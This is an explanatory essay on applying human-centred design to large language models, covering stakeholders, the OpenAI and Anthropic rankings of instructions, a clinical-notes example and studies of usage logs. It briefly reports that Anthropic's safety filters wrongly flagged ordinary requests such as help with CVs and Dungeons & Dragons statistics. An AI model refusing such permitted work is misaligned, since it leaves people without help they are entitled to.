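# Human-centred design for large language models: who the users are, what they need and how to find out

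## What is human-centred design, and what does it take for granted?

Human-centred design is a way of developing a system by studying the people who will use it, their tasks and their setting, and by repeatedly testing designs with them. Designers have practised it for about four decades, under this or a similar name, on office software, cash machines and mobile phones. More recently, they have applied it to large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text to produce text of their own. These models now power chatbots, coding assistants and tools for teachers, lawyers and doctors. Developers have to decide whom a model should serve and which of those people's goals should count. Human-centred design has methods for finding out both, but designers developed them for products with known users and tasks.

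The usual reference for human-centred design is Part 210 of *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which reviewed it in 2025 and left it in force. The standard defines human-centred design as an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable by focusing on how people use them and applying findings from ergonomics. Usability is how effectively, efficiently and satisfyingly specified users can reach specified goals in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness of the result, efficiency is how much time, effort and money the result takes, and satisfaction is how far the user's reactions match their needs and expectations. The context of use includes the users, their goals and tasks, their resources, and their physical, social and organisational surroundings.

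The word "specified" matters because nobody can measure usability without knowing who the users are and what they are trying to do. ISO gives the example of an interface that suits a young person downloading music to a phone but may be quite wrong for accessing company data on a handheld computer. ISO also prefers "human-centred" to "user-centred" because a system affects people who never use it, though it concedes that most practitioners treat the terms as synonyms.

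The work runs in a cycle of four activities. Suppose a hospital wants a new system for booking outpatient appointments. The designers first study the context of use. They sit with the booking clerks, interview patients and nurses, and write a profile of each group and an account of how booking works today. Next they specify requirements by listing what each group needs and settling conflicts, such as when the clinic wants full appointment lists but patients want a choice of day. Then they produce a design, first as sketches and paper screens and later as a working prototype. Finally they evaluate it by recording errors, times and complaints while clerks and patients try to make bookings, and monitoring continues after the launch.

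After a bad result, the designers may have to return to any earlier step. The screen may be confusing, a requirement may be wrong, or the designers may have overlooked a whole group of users, such as people who book on behalf of an elderly parent. ISO treats this repetition as unavoidable because many needs emerge only during development, when users become "better able to express their needs in response to potential solutions".

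### Where the method came from

Much of the cycle goes back to work at IBM. In *Designing for usability*, Gould and Lewis (1985) proposed three principles: focus on users early and continually, measure how people use the system, and repeatedly modify and retest the design. They contrasted this with trying to get a design right first time, and reported that designers did not always find the principles intuitive.

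Cockton (2008), in *Revisiting Usability's Three Key Principles*, found the evidence for the principles weaker than their fame would suggest. Gould and Lewis's main example was a voicemail system, but the principles emerged during that project, so it could not show what happens when a team follows them from the start. One of the system's better features, a reminder that a message still needed action, came from a user's suggestion during testing. Cockton also thought that an "early" focus on users was impossible, because technologists almost always start work before it can happen, when the users "may not yet exist".

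Scandinavian researchers came to the subject through labour politics. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to study new technology from the workers' point of view, and the resulting project ran from January 1971 to 1973. Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, called it Norway's first major research project run by a union without the employers. It produced technology agreements, textbooks and training programmes. Swedish and Danish projects followed later in the decade, amid fears that computers would take the skill out of people's work or replace them. Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, traces the tradition to a commitment to industrial democracy. Because of that commitment, participatory design gives the people affected a share in the decisions, whereas the ISO cycle allows their role to be limited to supplying data or evaluating solutions.

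The best-known of these projects, UTOPIA (1981–1984), brought researchers together with the Nordic Graphical Union to specify a computer system for newspaper page make-up. According to Bjerknes and Bratteteig's *User Participation* (1994), the printers found formal system descriptions too abstract to discuss. Mock-ups worked because the printers could show their skill by doing the job, with cardboard boxes as the mouse and laser printer and large sheets of paper as the screen. A vendor built a pilot from the specification and several newspapers tested it, but the vendor ran short of capital and no newspaper ever took the finished system into regular use. Participation also gave a voice to only some of the people the system would affect. Bjerknes and Bratteteig criticise the project for serving one union's members, while the mostly female typists, whose jobs would also change, had little visible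 effect on the outcome.

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning distinguish direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who don't but are still affected by its use. Their standard example is computerised medical records, which designers built for hospitals, insurers, doctors and nurses with too little regard for patients' privacy. In one of their own case studies, a large screen showed office workers a live view of the plaza outside. The researchers surveyed 750 people who walked through the plaza, and interviewed 30, about having their image appear on the screen. More women than men expressed concern about their privacy, which a study of the office workers alone could not have shown.

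Friedman and colleagues also distinguish usability from moral acceptability. In an example they borrow from the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, a system that questions unemployment claimants about their personal lives to catch fraud might be very easy to use, but people might still object to it.

### Needs, wants and choices

All these traditions try to discover what people need, and a researcher might record at least three different things as a need. ISO's *Systems and software engineering* (2023) defines a user need as a prerequisite for reaching an intended outcome in a particular context of use. One of its examples is a presenter who needs to know how much time is left in order to finish a talk within the limit.

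If we ask the presenter beforehand what would help, she may ask for a big clock on the back wall. This stated want is already a solution, whereas ISO defines a need as independent of any solution. If we give her the clock and also a colleague in the front row who holds up cards, and she looks at the colleague every time, we have an observed choice. It shows which of the two aids she used under pressure, but nothing about a third she wasn't offered, such as a watch that buzzes. She may still overrun, so somebody has to check when the talk ended to learn whether she got what she needed.

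Philosophers have also examined this distinction. *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, points out that people want many things they do not need and, as young children's eating habits show, may not want what they do need. Many claims of need are also incomplete until somebody adds a purpose. Mary might need a hat, for example, to avoid sunburn. Needs in ISO's sense all have this form, so a designer who does not know the goal cannot identify the need.

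What people say they want is sometimes poor evidence of what they need, but a designer who overrides it is deciding for them which goals matter. The encyclopedia entry gives an example from the philosopher James Griffin. A group of scholars must choose between an extension to their library and exercise equipment. An outsider could class the equipment as a need, because it serves health, and the library as a mere desire. Yet it would be odd to feel obliged to give the scholars the thing they value less.

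One modest, practical response is for designers to keep asking people why. Friedman and colleagues imagine older people who dislike a proposed video monitoring system for their homes. When asked why, one of them might say that they don't mind their family knowing somebody is visiting, but don't want them to know who. When asked why again, the same person might mention a new friend who is none of the family's business. A designer could then propose a system that shows the family there is a visitor without revealing who it is.

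### How a language model becomes a product

People build a language model product in stages, and at every stage they make decisions about users and goals, often without describing those decisions that way.

Developers first collect an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web, filter it, and train the model to predict how a passage continues. They have no particular user in mind at this stage, but their choice of text still favours some people over others, since a model will serve a language or dialect less well if the filters have removed most of it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that developers' own values shape what they count as good-quality text, and that many of the people who wrote the text don't know they contributed.

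In post-training, developers teach the model how to behave. They show it examples of good answers and collect preference data by recording which of several responses a person judges better. Training then shifts the model towards the kind of answer people preferred. At this stage, someone decides what "better" means. The annotators who compare responses stand in for the eventual users, but they do not necessarily apply their own standards. Ziems and colleagues note that a project manager or the client who ordered the data often chooses which values to prioritise.

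Some developers also write a behaviour specification, a public statement of how their models should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. In this document, they explicitly decide which requests the model should refuse, how it should handle disputed questions, and whose instructions prevail when instructions conflict. The document guides post-training, so they are also deciding which goals count for everyone who later uses the model.

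The next party is the operator, a business or developer that builds a product on someone else's model. An operator gives the model standing instructions, which users usually do not see. A bank might tell the model to answer questions about accounts and decline everything else. The operator may be the first to name a specific group of users and a specific task.

The interface comes last. A blank chat box suggests different uses from a "summarise" button inside a word processor, and price, supported languages and screen-reader support determine who can use the product. Features such as a memory of past conversations let people adapt the model to themselves a little, but Ziems and colleagues write that most end users have relatively little influence over the design.

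Developing a large language model seems to reverse the order of the ISO cycle, which begins with the context of use. A model may have no specific context until an operator adopts it, after it has been built. Developers do learn from one model's use when they train the next, so the process is a kind of cycle, but it begins from a technology, much as Cockton said such projects generally do.

### Four assumptions

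The classical method assumes that designers can identify the users. The hospital's booking system is used by clerks, nurses and patients, and a researcher can find all of them in the building. ISO's guidance also covers consumer products with scattered buyers, where developers aim at particular groups and recruit people to represent them. A general-purpose model, built for an open-ended range of tasks, has no such target group. Ziems and colleagues mention students with homework, professionals drafting reports, people seeking emotional support, novelists and translators, and then call the list endless. Indirect stakeholders are even harder to identify. Friedman and colleagues admitted, well before chatbots, that for some designs every human being could count as one. Their rule of thumb was to give priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups that it affects somewhat,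 but designers can apply it only if they can already tell who those people are.

Human-centred design also assumes that tasks are bounded. A booking begins when a patient asks for an appointment and ends when the right patient has a slot in the right clinic, so a tester can time it and count the mistakes. Someone using a general-purpose model may ask about a tax form, then a recipe, then how to talk to a brother after a quarrel. Success means something different for each request, and for the last one the user may not know what it would be. Usability is defined in terms of "specified goals", and a general-purpose model has no obvious goals to specify. Researchers can choose a task for an experiment, but their findings are then about that task.

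The classical view assumes that participants can judge a proposed design when they see it. A booking clerk who looks at a paper mock-up of a screen will notice that it has no place to request an interpreter. UTOPIA's printers could judge a mock-up made from a cardboard box because they knew page make-up well and could act out a working day with it. A paper mock-up can show a chatbot's screen but can hardly show its behaviour, which varies with every request. Participants who try the real model see only a few of the unlimited answers it could give. They may also be unable to tell whether those answers are right, because they asked about something they did not know.

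The fourth assumption is that designers can act on what they learn. If clerks complain that the booking form asks for the date of birth too late, a programmer moves the field. Such changes were never guaranteed, and UTOPIA's vendor, for example, ran out of money. Language models add further obstacles. A model's behaviour comes from training, so nobody can edit it the way a programmer edits a form, and a change made for one group reaches everyone else who uses the model. The people who hear the complaints may also work for an operator with no say over training. Even inside AI projects, according to *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025), early design still follows traditional software methods that give specialists in human-centred work limited influence.

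In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) apply the Scandinavian tradition to AI. They argue that communities cannot realistically take part in training the largest models because of the capital and scale involved, so they work mainly on systems that people build on top of those models. Much of the classical method applies again at that level. An operator making a booking assistant for the same hospital would know its users and their task, could test it with clerks, and could rewrite its instructions in minutes if they disliked it, which is faster than most hospital software changes. But if the underlying model handled some patients' language badly, new instructions might not help them much, and the operator would have to wait for the developer or switch to another model.

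## Who counts as a user or stakeholder of a general-purpose model?

Many people with a stake in a language model never use it. Ziems and colleagues sort the people involved into data workers, model developers, end users and indirect stakeholders. One person can have several of these roles. A nurse whose forum posts went into the training text might also plan meals with a chatbot and see a doctor who uses another model at work.

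Data workers supply the material for training. Some are annotators, who label text and compare responses. Others look for harmful behaviour before release, which can mean reading disturbing text for long stretches. Ziems and colleagues worry about the effect on their mental health. They also count people whose writing on the web went into the training text as data workers. Zhao, Ziems and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a brief for businesses based on the survey, warn of a risk to these people's privacy, because models can memorise personal details and reproduce them. Annotators have some influence within the standards that others set for them, while people who wrote the web text have influence only through what they happened to write.

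Model developers have by far the most influence because they choose the data, the training objectives and the tests. Their own risks are mainly legal and commercial. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm as one of three goals, so it has its own interests to consider when it weighs everyone else's. Influence within OpenAI is fairly widely spread. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), any employee can comment on the Spec or propose changes, and dozens have written parts of it.

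End users make the requests, and their feedback helps developers revise the model. Some of the risks to them build up slowly, such as relying too heavily on a model or losing skills through disuse. They can steer a model within a conversation, and those with enough technical skill can fine-tune one by training it further on their own examples. Developers treat some users differently. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

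Indirect stakeholders are affected by other people's use of a model. One example from Zhao and colleagues is a customer dealing with a company employee who uses one. Such people often contribute information about themselves without knowing it, as when the employee pastes the customer's complaint into a chatbot. If the chatbot's answer is wrong, the customer may suffer the consequences, and can hardly contest the model's part in them without knowing that the employee used one.

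This scheme has no separate group for operators, although they choose a product's users and its task. If the product misleads people, operators face complaints, legal claims and damage to their reputation. Zhao and colleagues say that businesses deploying models should consider customers, frontline workers, compliance teams, the people who contributed data and the communities that appear in it.

People who do not use AI are also easy to overlook. Some are ordinary indirect stakeholders, but others have decided against using a model or cannot get access to one. If a doctor refuses an AI tool, her hospital may still shorten everyone's appointments because her colleagues work faster with it. Her reasons for refusing would be useful to a designer, but usage records will not include them.

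### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank the parties

Ziems and colleagues do not rank their groups, but model developers have to set some order of priority because a model often receives conflicting instructions. OpenAI does this with a "chain of command", which gives every instruction a level of authority. The company rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 and announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values. It kept the ranking, and Mowshowitz (2026), who compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The third level is named after "developer", OpenAI's word for an operator.

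| Level | Whose instructions | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's, in the Spec itself | Nobody during a conversation |
| System | OpenAI's, in the Spec or in messages it adds to a conversation | OpenAI |
| Developer | The operator's, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; the operator can change the defaults |
| User | The end user's, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI and the operator; the user can change the defaults |
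| Guideline | OpenAI's, as weak defaults on matters such as tone | The operator or the user, even by implication |

Root rules are mostly prohibitions, for instance on helping to cause physical harm or break the law. Guidelines are much easier to override. For example, a user can override the guideline against swearing just by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults, which users and operators can change, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

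Suppose a bank builds an assistant on an OpenAI model and instructs it to discuss only the bank's own loans. A customer asks for the cheapest way to borrow £2,000, and a nearby credit union would charge less. The operator's instruction outranks the customer's request, so the model should leave the credit union out. OpenAI's default in favour of objectivity sits at user level, so an operator can explicitly override it. If the bank told the model to quote a false interest rate, the root-level rules on breaking the law would probably prevent it. Plenty of behaviour between these two cases is legal but does not serve the customer.

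OpenAI gives operators this latitude because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose out to competitors. That is plausible for a shopping assistant, which people can abandon in seconds. It is less plausible for the bank, because customers usually cannot see an operator's instructions and so may not know what they are missing. It is even less plausible when users did not choose the product, as with software their employer bought. OpenAI promises easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, but it only encourages operators to do the same.

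A user's interest can also conflict with their request. In a passage of the new Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the person reconsider, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made.

Anthropic covers the same parties in *Claude's Constitution*, but it writes mainly for Claude, its model, whereas OpenAI writes its Spec mainly for people. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Under the January 2026 constitution, Claude should generally trust operators more than users, but the order is not strict. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. The bank's assistant could therefore decline to discuss credit unions,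 but it should tell the customer that it cannot help with that, so that they can ask elsewhere. Third parties cannot give Claude orders, though Claude should still consider their interests. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, and the company says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. Like OpenAI, Anthropic concedes in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that its model may not always live up to the document.

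People outside the conversation are in a weaker position under OpenAI's scheme, because the chain of command ranks instructions and they give none. OpenAI assigns no authority to quoted text, images, recordings or the output of other software. This makes it harder for a stranger to hijack a model through a web page, but it also means that other people's wishes count only if someone with authority adopts them. OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as its own goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously, because training models to obey or disobey according to its view of what is good for society would make the company a judge of morality for everyone.

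Third parties therefore depend on rules that OpenAI writes with them in mind. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. OpenAI may also have slightly weakened third parties' position by moving the rule about controlling side effects from root to user level, where users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but also cites an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it changes nothing in practice, given what users could already do.

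### An example: drafting clinical notes

Ziems and colleagues illustrate indirect stakeholders with a model that helps doctors take clinical notes. Suppose a company builds such a tool on a general-purpose model and sells it to a hospital. The tool records each consultation and drafts a note, which the doctor edits and signs. The doctor is the end user and the company is the operator. Ziems and colleagues list patients, families and caregivers, insurers and hospital administrators among the indirect stakeholders, but do not say what each group wants. A design team could make a reasonable guess, but would have to ask them to find out.

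The doctor probably wants a short, accurate draft that is ready before the next patient comes in. The patient wants the record to be right, and may want some things left out. A daughter who looks after her father wants to know which tablets have changed and what should worry her. Administrators want complete notes in a uniform format, because they use them for billing and answering complaints. The insurer wants evidence that the treatment was necessary, and would be suspicious of a tool that made every case sound more serious than it was.

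These wants conflict in at least two places. Suppose a patient mentions that she has been drinking more since her husband died, and asks the doctor to keep it out of the notes. Her insurer would like to know. A doctor typing the note could leave the remark out, but a tool that summarises the whole recording may well include it. Under OpenAI's chain of command, the patient's request has no authority because it reaches the model as part of a recording. The doctor can repeat it as an instruction, which does have authority, unless the operator has told the model to include every mention of alcohol. The doctor would then have to delete the line by hand. The patient therefore depends on the doctor's goodwill and on settings that she and the doctor may never have seen.

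The other conflict concerns how carefully the doctor checks the draft. Suppose writing a note takes her six minutes, skimming a draft takes one, and checking it line by line takes four. The patient, who would suffer from a wrong dose, is better off if she checks every line. An administrator who has already filled the saved time with another appointment would prefer her to skim. Nobody has given the model conflicting instructions, so ranking instructions cannot resolve the conflict. The outcome depends on the hospital's schedule and on the interface, which could highlight each dose and require the doctor to confirm it.

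### Deciding whom to put first

Ziems and colleagues say there is no formula for choosing among indirect stakeholders. They suggest that designers consider who has little representation in design decisions, who is most likely to suffer harm, whether immediately or later, and who might benefit in unintended ways.

In the hospital, patients and their families are the stakeholders most obviously left out. Administrators buy the tool, doctors try it out, and an insurer can influence it by setting conditions for payment. Some patients are even more likely to be left out. A man who speaks an uncommon dialect may get a less accurate transcript, and if he also has difficulty reading the hospital's language, he is less likely to notice the mistake and complain.

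Patients also face the most serious immediate harm, from a wrong dose or an allergy left out of the note. The long-term harms are harder to identify. A mistake in one note can be copied into the next, and doctors who no longer write up their own cases may get worse at thinking them through. That loss of skill would harm people whose consultations the tool never recorded, including patients of a doctor who has since moved to a hospital without it.

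Other people can become stakeholders because they benefit in ways the designers did not intend. The daughter might find the note a better guide to her father's tablets than his memory of the appointment, and the company could then add a plain-language version. The insurer may also benefit, because fuller notes give it more grounds to dispute claims. The design team should know this, but it is hardly a reason to design for the insurer.

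The criteria help a team identify stakeholders, but they don't tell it how to weigh a small risk of serious harm to one patient against five minutes saved at every appointment. Friedman and colleagues' rule of thumb would include the patient because the harm is severe and the doctors because there are many of them, but it doesn't resolve this trade-off either. The criteria also don't determine what high-priority stakeholders are entitled to. Patients might get an interview, a seat on the committee that buys the software or a right to refuse recording, and these give them very different amounts of power.

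Designers also have to judge who is likely to suffer before they have studied anyone, so their first list will reflect what they already believe. In this case, the people writing it would probably work for the company or the hospital, both of which want the tool to succeed.

### Does the list ever end?

The list of stakeholders for the clinical notes could easily grow. Pharmacists, billing clerks and doctors at other hospitals may read the notes, as may lawyers if something goes wrong. Employers who pay for health insurance have an interest in what the insurer spends. If designers had to consider everyone, they would never finish, and they might reasonably ignore a duty that nobody can fulfil. Ziems and colleagues grant that listing every indirect stakeholder can seem intractable. They reply that the list is meant to help designers identify the most consequential people early and involve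 them throughout, and that designers need not aim to complete it.

For a single product, this reply is fairly convincing. Adding a name to a list takes much less work than interviewing someone, and after a while new names stop adding new interests. For example, the pharmacist and the patient both want the dose to be right. A team could sensibly stop when several additions in a row have raised no new concern. It might still miss somebody, because it can rank only the people it has thought of, so it would need a way for people who don't use the tool to complain after the launch.

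The reply is much weaker for a general-purpose model. Clinical notes are one of its very many uses, and knowing who matters most there is little help in deciding who matters most when a debt collector uses the same model to write letters. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to repeat the exercise for every product that operators build, including ones nobody has imagined yet.

Developers leave much of this work to operators and attach conditions to some uses. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), for example, clarified the company's requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance, with effect from 12 November. Developers also write some rules that neither operators nor users can override, and these can protect people nobody has identified. OpenAI's models should refuse to help make a bomb whether or not anybody knows who it would hurt. But these rules mostly forbid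 things. They will not produce a readable account of the father's tablets for his daughter, because somebody first has to find out that she needs one.

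## What do records of use show about users and their purposes?

If the daughter in the clinical notes example pasted her father's note into a chatbot and asked which tablet was making him dizzy, the company that runs the chatbot would have a record of the conversation, and with it some evidence of what she needs. OpenAI and Anthropic hold enormous numbers of these records and have published several studies of them. The records are the most direct evidence of what people do with language models. They also contain a lot of private information, in this case about the health of a man who may never have used a chatbot.

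### How companies analyse conversations that nobody reads

Both companies use a model to read the conversations so that employees don't have to. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system, which the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights.

Clio starts with a sample of conversations. For each one, a model answers a set question, such as what the user is asking for, and leaves out anything private. Its summary of the daughter's conversation might be "asks about side effects of a relative's medicines". The software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. It treats these lists as positions in space and groups nearby summaries using a method called k-means, which places a chosen number of centre points, assigns every summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of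 its members, and repeats until the groups settle. A model then reads a sample from each group and writes a title and description. Finally, Clio arranges the groups, which can number thousands, under a few dozen broad headings.

Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic as aiming for at least 1,000 users in every group. A model also checks the finished descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

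Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It identified the right broad category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. When they audited a run on 5,000 real conversations, they found no groups with private information. But they could not formally guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from Clio's output. When Anthropic looks for abuse, it also relaxes some of the privacy protections by dropping the minimum group sizes and letting a few authorised employees trace results to individual accounts.

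*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI's researchers, sorted messages into categories written in advance. The researchers drew about 1.1 million conversations at random and picked one message from each. A tool called Privacy Filter removed names and other identifying details. A small model then labelled each message, using up to ten earlier ones as context because a message like "10 more" is unclear on its own. The labels recorded whether the message was for paid work, which of 24 topics it concerned, and whether the user was asking for information, wanted something done or was just expressing a view or feeling. The researchers compared the model's labels with human ones on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users had agreed to share.

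For a separate analysis of occupations, an outside partner approved only queries that returned groups of at least 100 users. If the sample had included only 99 anaesthetists, they would have appeared in the results as part of a broader group, such as medical professionals, or not at all.

Fixed categories make it easy to compare one month with another, but researchers can find only what they thought to list. In OpenAI's scheme, the daughter's question would probably count as "Health, Fitness, Beauty, or Self-Care", a category that also includes questions about shampoo. If enough other people had asked similar questions, Clio might group them together, and a designer could learn much more from that group.

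Normally only the companies can run these analyses, so they also choose the questions. In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR design their own studies, and sampled about 250,000 conversations for each. The pilot excluded Team and Enterprise customers, as well as API customers, who connect their own software to the model, so it revealed little about products that operators build.

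### What people do with ChatGPT

The ChatGPT study covers messages sent from free and paid personal accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues left out users who were not logged in, gave their age as under 18, or had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. They also left out deleted conversations, which may well have included some of the most sensitive.

By July 2025, ChatGPT had around 700 million users, equivalent to about a tenth of the world's adults, and they were sending 18 billion messages a week. Daily messages had grown from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later, and the share unrelated to work had risen from 53% to 73%. Work messages more than tripled in that year, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold. People who had used ChatGPT for longer also came to use it more for things other than work,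 so newcomers were not the main reason for the shift.

The work share continued to fall until December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). People may not be using OpenAI's models less for work, though. OpenAI warns in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that its consumer figures understate use at work and in education because they exclude Codex, its programming agent, and its products for businesses and schools. For example, an accountant who moves from a personal account to one her employer pays for is no longer counted.

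Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and health questions, stayed at about 29%. Tutoring and teaching alone accounted for a tenth of all messages. Seeking information rose from 14% to 24% in a year, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. About two-thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text the user had supplied.

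Designers can use these counts to correct their assumptions. A team that tested a chatbot only on office tasks would have ignored almost three-quarters of what people used ChatGPT for. An earlier study, based on online posts and articles, ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and argue that the earlier study's sources were probably unrepresentative.

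The logs are less reliable evidence of who the users are. Chatterji and colleagues estimated the balance of men and women by comparing the first names of over 1.1 million users with public lists of the genders usually associated with names. They excluded names that were ambiguous, missing from the lists or classified differently by different lists. Among the rest, about 80% of active users had typically masculine names in the first months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but 48% did in June 2025. OpenAI reports that users with typically feminine names were still in the majority in early 2026.

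Errors in the name lists are unlikely to explain such a large change, so the gender gap has probably narrowed a lot. But the method cannot identify non-binary people, and it may work better in countries whose names the lists cover well. It also cannot explain why men adopted the technology earlier.

### Why Claude's records look different

The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's recurring report on the use of Claude, classified about 35% of weekday conversations and just under 50% of weekend conversations as personal. These figures cover ordinary chats and Cowork, a product for longer tasks that Claude does more independently. The most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth, even though the figures exclude Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

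Anthropic used to take seven-day samples for the Index but now samples continuously, so it can track use by the hour. People asked for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average, and requests for sleep advice peaked at about 5 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

Claude appears to be used for work and ChatGPT mostly for other purposes, and some of that difference is real. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, whereas an earlier Anthropic study had put the figure at about 33% of work-related Claude conversations. They attribute the gap partly to differences between the two companies' users. The range of products also matters. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in a year, perhaps because programmers had moved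 to coding agents and other software built on the same models.

The companies' methods also account for some of the difference. The Anthropic study of programming counted only conversations that might involve an occupational task, which made programming look more common than it would among all conversations. The companies categorise personal use differently. OpenAI's classifier separates work from everything else, while Anthropic has a third category for coursework. A student's history essay would presumably count as non-work at OpenAI, but as coursework rather than personal use at Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers also label one message from each conversation, while Anthropic labels the whole conversation. Because of these differences, subtracting one company's percentage from the other's does not give a meaningful result.

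In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published studies of scientists, and their results differed even within this one profession. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions, in which the most common task was data analysis. A designer with access to only one company's logs might therefore misjudge what scientists mainly need.

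### What leaves no trace in the logs

People who stay away from a product do not appear in its records. The research organisation Ithaka S+R surveyed biomedical researchers and found that over 60% had experimented with generative AI in their research, but most used it sparingly or had stopped. Accuracy was among their biggest concerns. More than half were strongly interested in tools made for biomedicine, but only 14% had used one. A log would contain a few early sessions from some of these people and then nothing, and analysing those sessions would not reveal the kind of tool they wanted.

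Abandoned attempts are also difficult to detect. Chatterji and colleagues tried to measure satisfaction by having a model look for pleasure or annoyance in the user's next message. By July 2025, good interactions were more than four times as common as bad ones. But if the daughter gets a baffling answer about the tablets, closes the window and rings the pharmacy, there is no next message, and the classifier records her reaction as unknown. It would record the same result if she had left because the answer was perfect.

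Logs also don't show what happened after the chat. Tamkin and colleagues list this among Clio's fundamental limits, along with its inability to establish what users really intend. The January 2026 edition of the Index includes a measure of success, which Anthropic (2026) obtained by asking Claude questions about each transcript. Claude can judge from a transcript whether an explanation of the tablets looks correct and complete, but not whether the father stopped taking the wrong one.

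Logs also reveal little about needs that a product does not appear to meet. Requests involving images and other media rose from 2% of ChatGPT messages to just over 7% within a year, with a spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image-generation features. Many people had probably wanted images in March, but the March logs would have shown little sign of it. Similarly, a woman who assumes that a chatbot cannot read her father's handwriting will not upload a photograph of his medication diary, so her need will not appear in the logs.

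One company's records also cover only part of what each user does. In *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten people aged 23 to 29 to keep a diary of their AI model use for four days, and then interviewed them. All ten regularly used at least two services. They made 129 entries, each recording which model they had chosen and why.

Every participant had a main model and turned to others when necessary, but they differed in how they divided work and personal use. Four used the same main model for both. Three used theirs for work and saw little need for it in their private lives. The other three had one main model for work and another for personal use. One of these, a computer science student, asked a fast version of Google's Gemini about pharmacies and car maintenance but used OpenAI's most powerful model for work, because fixing a cheaper model's mistakes took him more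 time than he saved. OpenAI's records would therefore show only his work, while Google's would show mostly errands.

Participants also split single tasks between companies. A software developer brainstormed an essay with ChatGPT and gave it to Claude to polish. A designer pasted ChatGPT's answers into Gemini, asked for supporting evidence, and then asked ChatGPT whether that evidence was correct. Google would have recorded a search for evidence, and OpenAI would have recorded two apparently ordinary requests. Neither company would have the whole sequence, which might be the best clue that she needed a way to tell whether an answer was true.

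Pyo and colleagues recruited people who combined several models, so their study can't show how common this is. It does show that when a task rarely appears in one company's logs, the reason may only be that people use another company's model for it.

### Is a count of uses a list of needs?

ISO defines a need as independent of any solution, whereas a log records what people tried to do with the solution they had. The log is evidence of what they chose to do, as were the presenter's glances at her colleague's cards.

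Logs can reveal specific needs that a product is failing to meet. When Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's safety filters, they found that the filters often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and job applications, perhaps because these documents contain so much personal information. The filters also wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters as harmful. The purpose of each request was clear and the fault was in Anthropic's own system, so the company could recognise these mistakes from little more than a count of uses, without interviewing job applicants.

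Counts are much less useful for deciding which needs matter most, because a request for a pancake recipe and a question about a dangerous combination of drugs each count once. Minimum group sizes are justified because they protect privacy, but they make this problem worse by removing rare uses altogether. A developer who ranked needs by frequency would neglect small groups, such as speakers of an uncommon language, and the people with the rarest needs may have the fewest alternatives.

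Anthropic's study of scientists offers a more direct test, because the company also surveyed 528 scientists about which activities matter most to research results. Coming up with ideas and hypotheses ranked first, and gathering data ranked second. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) gives the usage figures and Anthropic's estimates of how researchers spend their time.

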